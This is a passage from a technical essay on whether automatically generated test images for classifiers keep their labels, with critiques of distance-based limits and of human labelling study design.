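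|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 92% (69 of 93) | 79% (41 of 68) | 94% (17 of 20) |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 99% (98 of 99) | 50% (35 of 73) | 95% (19 of 20) |
| Sinvad | Code of a generative model | 58% (56 of 96) | 9% (6 of 74) | 83% (5 of 10) |
| Feature Perturbations | Inner layers of a generative model | 54% (50 of 94) | 46% (28 of 75) | 100% (20 of 20) |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 93% (89 of 96) | 9% (4 of 76) | – |

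An average of only 38 percent of the valid house-number images kept their label. The clearest case is Sinvad, where people recognised a digit in 90 percent of the house-number images, but it was usually no longer the original 5.

On digits, 87 percent of the failures reported by the two pixel-level tools were real, compared with 56 percent for the two generative tools. On house numbers, the figures were 54 and 23 percent. The pixel-level tools probably did better because adding noise to a 5 leaves the 5 in place, whereas a generative model can redraw it as a 3. The gap was small on photographs, where every failure reported by Feature Perturbations was real. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Feature Perturbations did better than Sinvad because it keeps the model's internal values within the range seen in training.

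Half of the valid house-number images that DLFuzz produced were counted as having lost their label, which is hard to explain by real label changes because DLFuzz adds only slight noise. The pictures are small and blurry and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit, so people might have misread some of them even without the noise. Riccio and Tonella don't report how accurately people labelled the unaltered images, which would have settled this.

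The other reports aren't all false alarms, because some images were unrecognisable and the classifier may also have misclassified the new digit. The study doesn't show how often the classifier returned the class that people saw, so it gives only an upper limit on the share of false alarms.

The samples are also small. Sinvad's 9 percent on house numbers is about 6 images out of 67, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 18 percent. Even a perfect score on 20 photographs is compatible with a true rate as low as 83 percent. A 5 needs only a small change to become a 3 or a 6, so seeds showing other digits might keep their labels more often.

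### From reported failures to real ones

In their 2024 benchmark, Maryam and colleagues used the same search with three kinds of generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and reconstruct them from those codes. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it step by step, here guided by a text prompt.

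Each model made 100 seed images for each of five tasks, and the search started from the ones the classifier got right. It ran for up to 250 rounds, with 25 variants in each. Maryam and colleagues ran the search at two mutation strengths, and the first step was ten times as large at the higher one. In total, 364 people assessed the results.

The outcomes varied widely. On house numbers at the higher strength, the diffusion model produced 95 reported failures. People agreed that 22 of these were valid, and only 4 of the 22 still showed the seed's digit. On pizzas at the lower strength, the same kind of model produced 71 reported failures, of which 70 were valid and 65 still showed a pizza.

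Adding up the three models gives these totals:

| Images | Strength | Reported failures | Valid | Valid and label kept | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Low | 56 | 28 | 13 | 23% |
| Handwritten digits | High | 282 | 175 | 90 | 32% |
| House numbers | Low | 135 | 54 | 27 | 20% |
| House numbers | High | 244 | 78 | 27 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low | 156 | 85 | 38 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | High | 195 | 88 | 46 | 24% |
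| Teddy bears | Low | 185 | 153 | 71 | 38% |
| Teddy bears | High | 186 | 167 | 78 | 42% |
| Pizzas | Low | 183 | 170 | 122 | 67% |
| Pizzas | High | 197 | 179 | 122 | 62% |

Overall, 634 of 1,819 reported failures (35 percent) were real. This count is cautious because images on which the two assessors disagreed are treated as invalid here, whereas Riccio and Tonella left them out of the total.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation, and the table supports this finding for most of the tasks. The exception is house numbers, where the higher strength added 109 reported failures but the number of real failures did not increase.

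The experiment also compares searches that start with different step sizes, so it can't show what would happen if a tester strictly limited the total change. The search doubles its step after every round without improvement and returns to the initial step once the score improves. Four unsuccessful rounds in a row are enough to make the small step larger than the initial large one. Variants also inherit their parents' changes.

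### Why a search for failures finds changed labels

As with DeepHunter's mutants, a few changed labels can account for a large share of the reported failures. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 images and the correct label changes in 50 of them. If the model is wrong on 2 percent of the other 950, there are 19 true failures. A good model will usually return the new label on the 50 changed images. If it does so 95 percent of the time and returns the old label otherwise, there will be about 47 false alarms, because the test still uses the old label. About 71 percent of the reported failures are then false, although 95 percent of the images kept their label.

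In general,

false share = c·a / (c·a + (1 − c)·e)

where c is the share of images whose label changed, a is the share of those on which the model returns the new label, and e is the model's error rate on the rest.

The share of reports that are false grows as the model improves. If the error rate falls from 2 to 0.5 percent, true failures drop to about 5 while false alarms stay at about 47, so about 91 percent of the reports are false. Even if a very careful transformation changes the label of only 10 of the 1,000 images, a model with an error rate of 0.5 percent will still produce about two false alarms for every true failure.

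This would also explain why people in *DILLEMA* rejected far more of the misclassified images than of the random sample.

A search adds a further problem, because it keeps trying variants of a seed until one produces a mismatch. Suppose it tries up to 100 variants of each of 1,000 seeds, and each variant independently has the same odds as in the first example. The search will then report a failure for about 999 of the seeds. For the better model, with an error rate of 0.5 percent, it will report about 995. The first model makes four times as many errors as the better one, but their failure counts are almost the same, and most of the reports are false for both.

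Real searches don't pick variants at random, and the benchmark's fitness score tends to favour variants whose label has changed. At the higher strength, the search found a failure for at least about 97 percent of the usable seeds in every combination of task and generative model.

Kang, Feldt and Yoo, who developed Sinvad, expected it to produce ambiguous images. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024), they argue that a search through all possible pixel patterns can exploit quirks of a network without changing what the picture shows. If the search is confined to realistic images, and the classifier handles realistic images well, the search can confuse the classifier only with images that also confuse people.

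One study altered each of 100 handwritten digits and 100 letters with Sinvad and with two pixel-level attacks, until the classifier was on the border between two classes. Three hundred people rated how much each image resembled either class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score is 5 minus the difference between the two ratings, so an image that looks equally like a 7 and a 9 scores 5. Sinvad's images were more confusing than those of either attack, but the effect was only small to medium, so many of Sinvad's images must have been fairly clear.

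Kang and colleagues treat this confusion as evidence that Sinvad searches among realistic images, and they use it to locate a classifier's boundary between two classes. That is a reasonable use of the tool, but the false alarms come from treating the seed's label as the correct output for an image that the search has pushed towards another class.

If the argument is right, the share of real failures should be higher for weaker classifiers, because they misclassify many images whose meaning hasn't changed. The benchmark partly supports this. Its ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of 75 percent, and 64 percent of the reported failures on pizzas were real. The house-number classifier had an accuracy of 95.2 percent, and only 14 percent of its reported failures were real. But the handwritten-digit classifier was the most accurate, at 99.5 percent, and 30 percent of its reported failures were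 real, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. How easily one class turns into another probably matters too. Changing a few pixels can turn a 5 into a 3, while few things in ImageNet look almost like a pizza.

Most of the classifiers in these two studies are old designs. Riccio and Tonella used LeNet, from the 1990s, for handwritten digits, and both studies used VGG networks, a design from 2014, for photographs. A current classifier would make fewer real mistakes on the same images, so a larger share of the reported failures would probably be false alarms.

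### Ranking generators by their failures

Papers on test generators often compare tools by the number of failures they find, which gives an advantage to tools that change an image's correct label. On house numbers at the higher strength, the diffusion model produced the most failures (95, against 83 for the GAN and 66 for the VAE) but the fewest real ones (4, against 15 for the GAN and 8 for the VAE). On handwritten digits at the lower strength, the diffusion model produced 44 failures, of which 6 were real, and the GAN produced 8, of which 5 were real.

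(Human checks don't prevent every mistake in such comparisons. The text of the benchmark credits diffusion models with preserving up to 32 times as many labels as GANs on CIFAR-10. The paper's table shows 37 against 5, which is 32 more.)

An automated validity check can make the ranking of tools less accurate. Riccio and Tonella also ran DAIV and SelfOracle on the images. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, and DAIV rejected about half of DeepXplore's. DAIV's results clearly favor Sinvad, but DeepXplore had 41 real failures and Sinvad had 6.

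Weissl and colleagues more recently tested newer ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer. Their tool, HyNeA, attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network until the classifier returns a chosen wrong class, while penalising changes to the original picture's pixels. They compared it with Mimicry, which blends the codes of two classes in a GAN, and with GIFTbench, the diffusion-based search from Maryam and colleagues' benchmark.

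| Generator | Attempts ending in a misclassification | Images that kept their label, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 79% |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 46% |
| Mimicry | 82–95% | 29% |

HyNeA and GIFTbench are tied on reported failures, and Mimicry is close behind. But if the human verdicts hold for all the images, 100 attempts yield about 79 real failures with HyNeA, 46 with GIFTbench and 24 to 27 with Mimicry. HyNeA's result shows that a search on a good classifier can produce images that mostly keep their labels. The penalty on pixel changes is a likely reason.

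These figures are rough because only twenty people gave usable answers, and they saw just 20 images from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and 4 from GIFTbench. In the benchmark, which had far more images, the diffusion model's results varied by class. It kept the label in 86 to 93 percent of its valid pizza images but only 49 to 56 percent of its valid teddy bear images, so judging GIFTbench on four images could easily be too harsh.

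A fairer comparison would count real failures per seed. People must label images to do this, but a sample is enough. If they label 100 reported failures chosen at random, the share of real ones in the sample will usually be within 10 percentage points of the share among all reported failures.

### Recent attempts to keep the label

Some newer generators are designed to reach a failure with fewer changes. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) represents handwritten digits as curves, as DeepJanus does. DeepJanus moves the curves' control points at random, while XMutant computes a heat map of the parts of the image that most influence the classifier and moves a point near one of them. After 1,000 rounds, the best versions of XMutant had found a failure for 99 percent of the seeds, compared with 70 percent for DeepJanus.

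Ten people then labelled a selection of the failing digits. They recognised about 90 percent of XMutant's images as digits, and about 70 percent kept their label. DeepJanus scored lower on both measures, and its scores fell as the number of rounds grew. In Riccio and Tonella's study, 93 percent of DeepJanus's valid handwritten digits had kept their label. The two studies used different seeds and settings, but the decline in Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that any such figure for a generator needs to be reported with the number of rounds.

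Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, try to keep the label by staying closer to typical images. They blend the code w of a GAN image with the code of a rival class, and look for the smallest blend that changes the classifier's output. Before blending, they pull the code towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting the truncation parameter ψ to 1 leaves the latent code unchanged, while smaller values produce more typical but less varied images. Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 failing images for each setting that had passed limits on SSIM and pixel distance, then had people check whether each image was a plausible example of its class.

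| ψ | Handwritten digits accepted | Clothing accepted | CIFAR-10 pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| 0.8 | 16 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| 0.5 | 17 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

People rejected more than half of the digits made without this step, even though the digits met a strict similarity limit. Setting ψ to 0.6 nearly doubled the number they accepted. With only 25 images per setting, the difference between 17 and 20 may be due to chance, so 0.6 may not be the best value.

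Clothing images lost few labels at every setting. This may be because, as Kang and colleagues reasoned when they left clothing out of their human study, it is hard to imagine a picture that could be both a sneaker and a T-shirt. A blend that no longer looks like a sneaker is unlikely to pass for a T-shirt, whereas many blends of a 4 and a 9 are good 9s.

Merabishvili and colleagues also count accepted failures per seed, so a generator does not score higher for producing useless images. For digits, this rate doubled from 2.2 percent without the extra step to 4.4 percent with it at ψ = 0.6.

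Another approach is to check for the labelled object before looking for the hardest image. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) begin with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds details to it, and an image generator draws the results. An object detector discards any picture in which it can't find a dragonfly. The method then selects the remaining picture with the highest classifier loss and adds more details to its caption in the next round.

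Seven people checked the detector against 699 pictures made without it. The detector had passed 79 pictures that lacked the labelled object and rejected 99 that contained it. The paper's supplement gives its precision as 84 percent (the main text calls this figure recall). So about 16 percent of the pictures that pass don't show the object, and a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on all of them. The share may be higher among pictures selected for high loss, since leaving out the labelled object easily raises the loss.

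However, missing objects can't explain most of the failures. The average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers fell from 77 percent after one round of edits to 24 percent after three. Unless the detector is much less reliable on pictures from later rounds, most of the pictures that the classifiers get wrong still contain the labelled object.

A reported failure can also be a false alarm when the picture still matches its label. A hot-air balloon was one of the details that most often made a picture hard, and ImageNet has a class for balloons. If a classifier returns "balloon" for a picture of a dragonfly beside a balloon, it has named something in the picture, but the test still counts this as a failure. Sivakumar and colleagues let people answer that a picture contained both the labelled object and the one the classifier had named. However, their comparison with the detector uses only whether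 the labelled object was present, so it leaves out these false alarms.

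## Whether any distance between images can track a change of meaning

People rejected more than half of the digit images that Merabishvili and colleagues generated without truncation, although every image had passed limits on SSIM and pixel distance. Tightening those limits could help if they were too loose, but it will mostly discard good tests if distance doesn't measure what an image means.

### Three changes to a 1

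A standard image of a handwritten digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose a 1 is a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and two wide. Adding a row of ten white pixels at the top turns it into a 7. Brightening every pixel by 0.2 leaves a 1 on a dark grey background, and moving the stroke one pixel sideways also leaves a 1.

Besides L₀ (the number of changed pixels) and L∞ (the largest change), researchers often use the L₂ norm, or Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is √10 ≈ 3.2 for the ten added pixels and √(784 × 0.2²) = 5.6 for the brightening.

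| Change to the 1 | Label | L₀ | L∞ | L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten white pixels added | 7 | 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.2 | 1 | 784 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Stroke moved one pixel sideways | 1 | 40 | 1 | 6.3 |

(If the stroke is already white and can't get brighter, the brightened 1 is at about 5.5.)

The 7 is closer to the original 1 than the brightened 1 or the shifted 1 is, under both L₀ and L₂. Under L∞, the 7 and the shifted 1 are equally far from the original, while the brightened 1 is at a different distance. MindSpore's fuzzer uses a DeepHunter-style rule that accepts an image if at most 15 pixels change or if every change is below 0.2. This rule accepts the 7 and rejects both altered 1s, though the brightened 1 fails by the narrowest possible margin.

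### Distance in place of a label

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a norm limit as a form of "label propagation", in which any image close enough to a labelled one gets the same label. Researchers can then test a model automatically on images nobody has labelled. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) adds that human labelling is slow and expensive, and advises making the limit as large as possible without changing the class. But finding that limit requires knowing where the class changes, which takes the human labelling the limit was meant to avoid.

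Gilmer and colleagues also showed that such a limit can exclude images that are still readable. They took a digit classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and altered only the background, meaning pixels more than two steps away from the bright parts of the digit. The digits were still readable, but the classifier got none of them right. Drawing random lines across an image also caused errors, after a median of six attempts. By every norm, the images with altered backgrounds were so far from the originals that a limit wide enough to include them would also have included other digits. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that there is "no obvious function" for deciding whether a transformation has preserved an image's content.

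### Changing the label within the limit

A limit on distance can also let in images whose label has changed. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the separate question of whether a model's output changes when the label does. They built a network that turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards to recover the picture exactly. The classifier uses only a thousand of these numbers, which are the scores for the thousand ImageNet classes. They combined the class scores of one picture with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the class scores of the first. The network was about as accurate as VGG19, a common classifier of the time, so it was not unusually bad.

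These edits had no size limit, so they give no evidence about distance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, then looked for changed labels within a norm limit. One of their examples is a classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This protects it against nearly all changes smaller than 0.5. But if grey strokes with a value of 0.45 are added to a 1 so that people read it as a 4, the classifier deletes the strokes and still returns 1.

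Tramèr and colleagues, largely the same team, developed a way to make such edits automatically. To change as few pixels as possible, their program starts with a seed, such as an 8, and works as follows:

1. It takes training digits of other classes, rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them slightly, and keeps the version that differs from the seed in the fewest pixels, such as a 3.
2. It marks the pixels where the two digits differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into clusters.
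3. It applies different combinations of clusters to the seed, and a generative model helps to pick a combination that looks like a real digit.

Changing a single cluster of pixels was enough to turn one 8 into a 3. Clustering halved the number of changed pixels on average. For L∞, the program instead picks a target digit and moves each pixel's value towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw it agreed on a new label. By this measure, 55 of the 100 edits that changed few pixels succeeded. (The paper also lists 34 edits that kept the old label and 18 without agreement, which would make 107. The text of the 2019 version gives 48 successes, which would make the total 100.) Of the edits limited by L∞ distance, 21 percent succeeded at a limit of 0.3 and 37 percent at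 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and 26 percent of these edits succeeded at 0.3 and 88 percent at 0.4.

The ten-pixel 7 is therefore an easy case. The successful L₀ edits changed a median of 25 pixels, more than the fuzzer's rule allows. But changing 25 pixels gives a Euclidean distance of at most 5, still less than the brightened 1's. The L∞ results give more support for distance limits, since at 0.3 even a person trying to change the label usually failed. At 0.4 the same person usually succeeded, so a limit set slightly too high can lose most of its protection.

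### How often models agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues gave the successful edits to an undefended classifier and to five designed to resist small pixel changes. All six agreed with people on 99 percent of unaltered digits. The table shows four of them on the edited digits:

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Each pixel changed by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
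| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which turns pixels black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Designed to resist changes to a few pixels | 38% | 19% | 27% |

The undefended classifier did best on every kind of edit. However, the middle column rests on only about 21 images, and the comparison depends on which undefended classifier is used. In the 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended classifier matched people's labels on 54 percent of the L₀ edits and none of the L∞ edits, which was no better than some of the defended ones. For a stronger result, Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers of one design to resist progressively larger changes. The larger the changes a classifier was trained to resist, the less often it matched people's labels on the edited digits.

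They also tested a classifier with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87 percent of the standard test digits, it returns the original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic edits at that limit, it returned the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time (60 percent in the paper's introduction). On the 50 edits made by hand, agreement with people fell to 12 percent. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong for many of these images because people no longer see the original digit in them.

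These classifiers date from 2019 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The human answers still apply because they depend only on the digits.

### Why a fixed limit forces a choice

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with people's labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. Euclidean distance is not aligned, because the 7 is closer to the original 1 (3.2) than the brightened 1 is (5.6).

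If a tester sets the distance limit at 3, the test excludes the 7 but also the brightened 1, so it would miss any failure on that image. A limit of 6 includes both images. A model that returns 1 for every image within 6 of the original is then wrong about the 7, and a model that correctly returns 7 causes a false alarm.

The argument assumes that the label people give an image is correct and that a recognisable image with a different label lies within the limit. The error is certain only if the model also gives the same output everywhere within the limit. Real models are rarely so consistent, and the classifier trained against changes of up to 0.3 still agreed with people on over half of the L₀ edits. A model could also get both the brightened 1 and the 7 right, but a test that uses one distance limit and always expects the seed's label would penalise it.

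Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance, under which an image is always closer to images of its own class than to images of other classes, is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a tester could take one labelled example of each class and correctly label any new image by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance that is 0 if two images belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. A tester with an aligned distance could label changed images directly and wouldn't need the seed's label.

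The proof is about a distance that works for all possible images. A tester only needs a score that sorts the images one generator makes from one seed, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

The problem also occurs in photographs. The 2019 paper shows two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. One has a nearly invisible change with an L₂ of 24.3, while the other replaces the ball with a strawberry and has an L₂ of only 23.2. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem wherever pictures contain small objects, since removing a small object changes few pixels. Small objects can matter a great deal in road images. A distant pedestrian who fills 20 by 50 pixels of a 640 by 480 frame takes up 0.3 percent of it, so a limit of 2 percent would let a generator add or remove one.

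### Different readings at the same distance

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, compared images at similar distances directly. They showed 399 people either unaltered pictures, pictures altered to fool only a classifier, or pictures altered to fool people as well. For the digits, a member of the team made the last kind by hand in a photo editor. The table shows how often people gave the original label:

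| Images and amount of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L₂ of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The two sets of altered digits had about the same number of changed pixels, yet people gave the original label to nearly all of one set and almost none of the other. They were confident about the digits altered to fool them (4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5), so these had presumably become different digits. Confidence fell to about 3 for the CIFAR-10 pictures altered to fool people, probably because many had become hard to recognise, which is a loss of validity more than a change of label.

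Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower limit might have kept people from being fooled. It might also have excluded the changes that fool only a classifier, which a tester wants.

The CIFAR-10 pictures were made using SSIM, aiming for high SSIM in the pictures meant to fool only a classifier and low SSIM in the others. At the same Euclidean (L₂) distance, people did much better on the high-SSIM pictures, so SSIM picks up differences that L₂ misses. But replacing the animal in one photograph with a different animal gave an SSIM of 0.89, while adding noise to the original gave 0.77. A horse that had only been moved slightly scored 0.36. No SSIM threshold could accept the noisy animal and the moved horse while rejecting the new animal.

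Other researchers disagreed about how much image-quality scores improve on norms. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found them a "solid alternative" to norms for measuring how visible a change is. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested people on small changes and warned against using norms, SSIM or the features of deep networks to define a small change. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had, just as some testers copy parameter ranges from one another.

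### Limits on learned scores

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) replaced pixel norms with LPIPS, a distance based on a trained network's features. They wanted to allow any change that people wouldn't notice, whether it moved pixels, recoloured them or added noise.

To check whether LPIPS measures this, they showed people an original image and an altered copy for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers for seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each kind and strength correlated closely with the share of people who saw a difference (r = 0.94). This is good evidence that LPIPS puts different kinds of changes on a common scale. But a correlation between averages is weaker evidence about individual images, which a tester has to accept or reject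 one at a time.

People in this study also judged only whether they could see a change. They would answer "different" for both the brightened 1 and the 7, although only the 7 has a new label. An LPIPS limit strict enough to allow only invisible changes is safe, but Hu and colleagues' objection still applies, because the limit excludes conditions such as frost. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a visible patch can alter an image without changing its class.

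A looser LPIPS limit is also risky because it can admit pictures that look nothing like the original. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) set the limit at the LPIPS distance between an image and a slightly noisy copy of it. Within that limit, they searched for the picture closest in pixels to a completely different image, and they found such pictures. They also found that changes people could hardly see produced LPIPS distances up to three times the average distance between two unrelated images.

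Their remedy, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shift, flip, recolouring and shrinking to both images and averages the distance over many random combinations of these changes. When they searched for a picture that looked different but stayed within the distance limit, the results were about five times closer to the original than with LPIPS. E-LPIPS still matched people's judgments of which of two pictures was more like a third, doing so 69 percent of the time, about as often as LPIPS.

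*Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) redesigned the network so that a shift too small to see has little effect on the score, without training it on shifted images. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) questioned using LPIPS to limit attacks when it was uncertain whether LPIPS itself could resist invisible changes. *R-LPIPS* (2023) attributed the weakness to the underlying networks, since a score built on their features is sensitive to the same manipulation. Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out in 2018 that this was circular, because the best available scores depended on deep networks and researchers wanted those scores to test deep networks.

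Making a score stable under shifts and manipulation solves only part of the problem. Even a perfectly stable score can still place a 7 close to a 1, because the two digits look alike.

### When the generator makes only ordinary changes

Testers who use bounds or scores can reply that they aren't trying to turn a 1 into a 7. Brightening, blur and camera noise don't add a bar to the top of a 1, so it hardly matters that an image with such a bar lies within the limit.

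Sharif and colleagues' results on digit images support this reply. An algorithm that looked only for a classifier's mistakes changed 4.9 percent of the pixels on average, and people still gave the original label 97 percent of the time. Sharif and colleagues stress that an attack can produce harmless changes even under an inadequate norm, because other things also constrain its output. The better record of the pixel-level tools in Riccio and Tonella's study also fits this reply.

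The reply is weaker for the generators of 2025 and 2026, many of which redraw images. A search that blends one class with another, like the one Merabishvili and colleagues used, moves images towards a changed label from the start. HyNeA's results with a penalty on pixel changes suggest that distance can still help, but about a fifth of its images did not keep their label.

HiL-TV (2025) is the best recent case for using scores. Ghobari and colleagues withheld the images from its classifier partly so that shifts, lighting and noise would not affect its decisions, but several of its scores, such as MSE, change greatly when an image shifts by one pixel. The tool doesn't need an aligned distance, because it only has to learn how scores relate to human verdicts for one set of images.

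Gilmer and colleagues suggest a more modest use of transformations, which is to choose families of them that people agree preserve content and hold some out of training to test how a model performs on unfamiliar ones. Within one family, distance can be a reasonable measure of strength. Brightening a digit by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 gives Euclidean distances of 2.8, 5.6 and 11.2, and a tester can use that scale to measure how much brightening people tolerate. The result applies only to brightening. If people read digits easily at 5.6 and the tester uses the same limit for a generator that draws strokes, the generator can add up to 31 white pixels, although 25 were typically enough to change the label.

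## Whose answer counts and how people are asked

Testers check every bound, similarity score and automated judge against people's answers, which depend on whom the testers ask and how. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, who developed the image generator Feature Perturbations, write in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that in their earlier experiments, people judged about 80 percent of the generated images to have kept the seed's label. When Riccio and Tonella compared Feature Perturbations with other generators, the figure from their judges ranged from 46 to 100 percent, depending on the kind of image. Different images and settings may explain much of this gap, but the way each team asked may too.

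### Six ways of asking

Most of the studies in the table below used workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 answers for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they left unaltered, and published the answers as CIFAR-10H.

Dunn and colleagues (2021) judged the generated images themselves. They planted faults in classifiers, for example by training one to tell palaces from castles by the sky, and then looked for signs of the fault in the images. They acknowledged that this was partly subjective and published examples so that readers could check.

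| | Riccio and Tonella | Maryam and colleagues, benchmark | Hu and colleagues | Kang and colleagues, Sinvad | Peterson and colleagues, CIFAR-10H | Dunn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges** | 220 crowd workers | 364 crowd workers | About 2,000 crowd workers | About 300 crowd workers per dataset | 2,571 crowd workers | The researchers |
| **Answers per image** | 2 | 2 | 5 | About 30 | About 51 | Not stated |
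| **Viewing time** | No limit mentioned | No limit mentioned | 0.2 seconds | No limit mentioned; 6 to 7 seconds on average | No limit; about 4.5 seconds on average | No limit mentioned |
| **Seed shown** | No | No | No | No | No altered images | Yes |
| **Answer options** | Ten digits or "not a digit"; four options for photographs | Ten classes or "none"; eleven options for ImageNet | Car or not car | Likeness to each of two named classes, from 1 to 5 | Ten classes | Whether the planted fault shows |
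| **Quality checks** | One easy image; 95% approval on earlier work | One easy image; 95% approval on earlier work | Qualification test and sanity checks | Three unaltered images | An easy image every 20 questions | Published examples |
| **Disagreement** | Image discarded if only one judge calls it valid | Image counted as not valid | Goes into the share of correct answers | Ratings averaged | Full spread of answers kept | Not stated |

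### What the answer options do

A questionnaire can list all ten digits but not the thousand classes of ImageNet, so for photographs that started as pizzas, Riccio and Tonella offered four options: pizza, the class that the classifier had returned, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Suppose the classifier returned "burrito" for a blurry pizza. A person who would never have thought of a burrito may pick it because it is listed. The researchers would then record a changed label and mistake a real failure for a false alarm.

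The suggestion can't have had much effect in that study, because people still chose pizza for at least 94 percent of the valid photographs from three of the four generators. It could matter more for doubtful pictures. Maryam and colleagues listed the expected class and the eight classes the classifier returned most often, so no single wrong answer stood out, but every wrong answer on the list came from the classifier. Neither team tried two different lists on the same images, which would have measured the effect.

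A yes-or-no question about one class can lead annotators to accept ambiguous images. Merabishvili and colleagues asked annotators to confirm that each image was plausible for its class. An annotator can fairly accept a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 as a plausible 4, but it may also be a plausible 9. If the classifier returns 9, the result is counted as a failure, although the same annotator might have accepted 9 too.

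Hu and colleagues made people choose between "car" and "not car", which makes it hard to detect images that nobody can recognise. If 80 of 100 people can see the car and the other 20 guess, about 90 will answer correctly. With ten classes to guess from, about 82 would. The problem is worse for photographs without a car. When blur has turned a dog into a grey smear, "not car" is still correct, and everyone who sees only a smear will probably give that answer.

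A "can't tell" button would reveal which images people cannot label. But cautious people would press it more often than confident ones, and a classifier does not have that option. Forced choice, which requires people to pick a label, therefore makes it simpler to compare people with models. It suits a study of relative accuracy better than a check on whether test images are valid.

In the ratings that Kang and colleagues collected, people could indicate that an image resembled two classes, which a single choice doesn't allow. However, they rated only the two classes that the researchers named. If an image on the border between 7 and 9 has become a clear 3, people should rate it 1 for both, which gives it the highest possible confusion score. Random static would get the same score. To detect such images, Kang and colleagues also added the two ratings together. A clear 7 totals about 6 (5 for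 7 and 1 for 9), while static totals 2. Sinvad's digits averaged 6.12 and unaltered ones 6.24, so few of Sinvad's can have been static.

### A glance or a long look

Hu and colleagues showed each picture briefly, then showed a mask of random noise to limit how long the brain could process the picture. They did this to make the comparison with a machine fair, and they note that the people who label ordinary datasets take as long as they need.

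They did not repeat the experiment with a longer viewing time, but people given more time would probably have recognised more of the badly altered pictures. A brief glance therefore tends to narrow the range of alterations that people tolerate, which makes the task easier for a model tested within that range. This explanation fits the blurred car, which was easy to recognise but fell just outside the limit.

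Giving people a long look at the image is better for checking label preservation. A 5 that takes three seconds to make out is still a 5, so a classifier that returns 3 is wrong. A short time limit makes sense when the tester wants to know what a person could have recognised in the time available.

The images a person has already seen can also influence their answer. Riccio and Tonella divided 1,080 images among 110 surveys, about ten per survey, and every digit had started as a 5. Someone who has just seen six 5s may read the next doubtful shape as a 5. Peterson and colleagues avoided this by showing each person 20 pictures from each of the ten classes. They also shuffled the positions of the answer buttons between participants.

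Showing people the seed image gives an even stronger hint, because someone who has just seen a 5 knows which digit to look for in the altered version. It can be necessary, as with the power-grid photographs, where labellers had to notice missing equipment. But if the question is what the new image shows, people should answer before they see the seed.

### What happens when judges disagree

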